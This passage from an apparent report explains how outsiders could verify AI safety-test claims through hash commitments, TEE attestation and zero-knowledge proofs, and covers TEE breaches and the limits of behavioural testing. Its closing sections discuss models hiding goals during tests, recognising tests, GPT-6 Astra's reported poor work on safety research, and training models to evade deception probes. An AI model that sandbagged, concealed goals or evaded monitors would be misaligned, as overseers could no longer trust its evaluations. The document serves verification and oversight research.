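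If Anthropic had committed to its training schedule by publishing a hash of it in October, it could have revealed the schedule after announcing the training run's delay, and outsiders could have confirmed that the original start date had not been invented later. They would still have had to trust that Anthropic meant to follow the schedule. A company could also commit to two different schedules and reveal only the convenient one, so commitments are more useful in a public log where everyone can count them.

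### Hardware attestation

Unlike a company attestation, which relies on the company's word, a hardware attestation relies on a secure processor. The processor contains a trusted execution environment (TEE), a walled-off area with encrypted memory. In principle, even the machine's owner can't see or alter what happens inside. A safety test could run in a TEE.

1. The processor hashes the program it loads.
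2. The program hashes the model and the test, runs the test and adds up the score.
3. The processor signs a record of the hashes and the score, using a secret key tied to the chip.
4. Outsiders check the signature against the manufacturer's public key, and compare the hashes with the ones they expected.

If someone changes the score afterwards, the signature no longer matches.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

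A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that a computation is correct without revealing secret inputs, such as a model's weights. A language model computes an answer through billions of simple arithmetic steps. The developer commits to the weights and the result of every step, using an encoding that spreads any error across much of the data. Outsiders check a few random points in the encoded data. A hash of the commitments determines these points, so the developer can't steer the check away from an error. A false calculation will almost certainly fail the check. The developer also mixes in random numbers so that the points reveal nothing about the weights.

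### One test, step by step

Suppose again that a company claims its assistant refuses at least 95% of requests to write scam emails. Its test set contains 1,000 requests and a program that marks the replies. The company could use either an attestation or a proof for the third step.

| Step | What an outsider now knows | Whom the outsider must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The company publishes hashes of the model and the test set | The company can't change either file unnoticed | The company, about what the files are |
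| 2. It runs the test and announces that the model refused 962 requests | Only what the company says the score was | The company, about the score, unless an auditor gets both files and repeats the test |
| 3a. It runs the test in a TEE and publishes the signed record | This model got 962 on this test | The chip's maker, whoever has physical control of the machine, and the authors of the test program |
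| 3b. It publishes a zero-knowledge proof of the result | This model got 962 on this test | The mathematics, and the authors of the software that checks the proof |
| 4. It attaches an attestation or proof to every reply it sells | The model answering customers is the one the company tested | The same parties as in step 3 |

The company could still write an easy test, or train the model on the questions first. An independent auditor could prevent both by writing the test and keeping it secret until the company has committed to a model. The company could also run fifty tests and publish only the best score, much as Meta privately tried 27 models on Chatbot Arena. A public log would expose this if it recorded every test the company starts, rather than only the results it publishes.

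### The "Attestable Audits" prototype

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) presents a system for an auditor and a developer who don't trust each other. The auditor sends an encrypted test to a trusted execution environment (TEE), and the developer sends encrypted model weights, so neither sees the other's material. The TEE runs the test and publishes the result in a public log, along with hashes of the test and the model. Customers can later use the model in another TEE, which checks the model's hash against the log and signs each reply.

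The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU, the type of chip that normally runs AI models. Schnabl and colleagues used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per weight to fit in memory. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks and compared it with the uncompressed model running on an ordinary GPU.

| | In the TEE | On a GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1.84 tokens per second | 202 tokens per second |
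| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on general knowledge | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.6% |

At these speeds, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours in the TEE and eight minutes on the GPU. The TEE costs about 48 times as much, although the paper's introduction and conclusion give 21.7 times. The lower figure compares an ordinary processor with a GPU, without the added cost of the TEE. Quoting the conclusion without checking the table would understate the cost by more than half.

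Compressing the model also weakens the evidence, because the TEE can prove that the compressed version came from the full model but not that the two behave alike. Other differences between the two set-ups may explain part of the gap in correct answers.

Schnabl and colleagues expected that a TEE with a GPU could reduce the overhead to about five times. At the time, secure GPUs could not work together, which limited the size of the model. They can now do so over encrypted links, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes. *PAL*M* (2026), a later system, attests properties of large generative models using Intel processors with NVIDIA's H100 GPU.

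### How far can outsiders trust the hardware?

Researchers have broken TEEs repeatedly. In October 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported that researchers had extracted secret attestation keys from Intel and AMD machines with equipment costing under $1,000. Anyone with such a key could sign a false record. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that the company's technology is not meant to resist physical attacks of this kind. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position and adds that no fix is planned. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) demonstrated a software-only attack, which needs no physical access, on the root key of an older generation of AMD chips.

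Excluding physical attacks is more reasonable for ordinary cloud customers, who mostly worry about other software on a rented machine, than for safety tests. In a safety test, the developer may own the building and have a motive to cheat, so it would be better to keep the machine somewhere neither the developer nor the auditor controls. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the test on hardware from several manufacturers, which makes a false result harder to produce but creates more ways for the model's weights to leak.

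Sound hardware may still run a flawed program. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes two breaches at companies that run AI models in TEEs. At Phala, the breached server was in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At NEAR AI, an attacker exploited flaws in code inside the TEE between 6 and 8 November. An attestation there could correctly identify the code and still falsely reassure customers. According to Miller, the software had received only one professional audit. Volunteers do most of the checking, and four of their reviews, including one by Miller, missed a serious flaw in another company's encryption.

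### What zero-knowledge proofs cost

Proving a large model's answers was impractical until recently. The 2024 system zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove an answer from a model with 7 billion parameters, as measured in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, which a team from Anthropic and several outside institutions tested on a model with 400 billion parameters. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the main figures. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presented another system the same month.

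| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion active per token | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters |
| Proving speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens per second | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds, for 6.4 cents |
| Compared with running the model normally | About 72 times the GPU time, or 94 times under the heaviest load | 41 to 50 times as long |
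| Size of one proof | 18.8 MB | 135 MiB |
| Time to check one proof | 17 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

This overhead is too high for serving millions of customers, but not for a safety test. With FlashProve, the scam-email test would take about 2.6 hours on one GPU if each request and reply came to 1,024 tokens. Preparing the commitment to the weights, which is done once per model, would take another 39 minutes.

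That estimate leaves out some important limits. Solberg explains that, by default, FlashProve checks only one token per proof, the one that follows the text. A refusal is much longer than one token. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. Solberg built the other system and has an interest in the comparison, but anyone can check FlashProve's public code.

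FlashProve also works on at most 1,024 tokens at a time, which rules out most tests of agents. Even without that limit, a proof that the model's arithmetic was correct would not show that a simulated network the model attacked in a test was realistic, or that the tools it used gave correct answers.

FlashProve and Sable both prove the answers of a whole-number version of the model, rather than the original. Computers normally run these models with rounded decimals, so the result can depend on the order of the additions. Using whole numbers makes every step exact. According to Solberg, Sable's version chooses the same most likely next token as the original 86.3% of the time, while FlashProve's differs from its original at 7% to 9% of positions. A proven score therefore applies to the product only if the company also sells the whole-number version. Solberg shows this is feasible, since Sable's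 version generated text at 79% to 109% of the speed of a common compressed version.

In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to avoid the stand-in by checking random samples of the original computation. With the default settings, a company could replace nearly half the tokens in every reply and still pass. That may be good enough to catch companies that secretly use a cheaper model, which is what Song designed the system to do. It is far too loose for a safety test, because changing a few words can turn a harmful reply into a refusal. Lowering the tolerance to 10% would make the proof take about 6.6 times as much computation.

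The software that makes and checks the proofs can also have errors. Anthropic's team proved FlashProve's main security properties with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. But as Pogorelec reports, the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match.

Claims about a model's training are harder to prove than claims about its answers. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers models of up to 13 billion parameters. For the largest, proving a 512-token sample takes about 131 seconds, not counting the commitment to the model's weights. A full training run for a leading model uses trillions of tokens.

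### Can behavioural tests support the claim?

Suppose the company has proved its score of 962 refusals. By the Wilson formula, the failure rate could still be anywhere from 2.8% to 5.2%, so the test doesn't quite confirm the claim of at most 5%. Testing more requests would narrow that range, but the test still wouldn't represent real scams if its requests were all crude and real scammers disguised theirs. The proof doesn't establish that the test is relevant to safety, and would be just as valid for a spelling test that the company had labelled "safety". Readers need evidence about how scammers behave to judge relevance, which is why reporting standards such as STREAM ask developers to connect each test to a threat.

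Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that behavioural tests can't verify some claims. A model that hides a dangerous goal during testing gives the same answers as a model without one, so testers can't tell the two apart by their answers. They accept behavioural tests for showing that a model has some ability or for measuring its bias, but not as proof that it has no hidden objectives or never deceives. They call a safety claim "fragile" if outsiders can't reproduce the check or if the evidence doesn't support the conclusion, and add that a fragile claim may still be true.

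Seth and Sankarapu also reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks, and found an "audit gap" between the access needed to produce the required evidence and the access that independent testers get. This review is the weaker half of the paper. California's SB 53, for instance, doesn't demand proof that a model has no hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu say they are judging whether outsiders could verify a claim, not what would satisfy a court, so "demands" in the paper's title is too strong. They checked only four of the 21 documents against the primary text. SB 53 was one of the four, yet they list civil penalties among the things it dropped from an earlier bill, when it has them too.

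The argument about hidden goals is more convincing, though it applies fully only to a model that hides perfectly. GPT-6 Astra did not, since OpenAI's matched coding tasks exposed its poor work on safety research. If a good test finds nothing, that is some evidence against a hidden goal, but weaker evidence if the model can recognise tests, as Astra often seemed to. Behavioural tests can therefore provide evidence against a hidden goal but can't rule one out.

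Seth and Sankarapu also want testers to look inside the model. One method is a linear probe, a simple statistical check on a model's internal activity. They cite a study in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive replies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. If one reply in 1,000 were deceptive, such a probe would raise about ten false alarms for every deceptive reply it caught. A developer might also train a model so that the probe misses its deceptive replies.

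Seth and Sankarapu regard this risk of replacing one kind of fragile evidence with another as the best objection to their proposal. They answer it by combining three kinds of evidence: the probe, an experiment that disables parts of the model to see whether its behaviour changes, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. In their proposed pilot, an outside verifier would repeat all three inside a TEE, which would protect the weights, and would publish the outcome whatever it was.

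They think secure hardware can already run the probes and smaller experiments on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not the full set on the largest models. They would substantially change their position if, within two or three years, behavioural tests routinely caught hidden objectives before release, or if pilots found that looking inside a model worked no better than well-designed behavioural tests.
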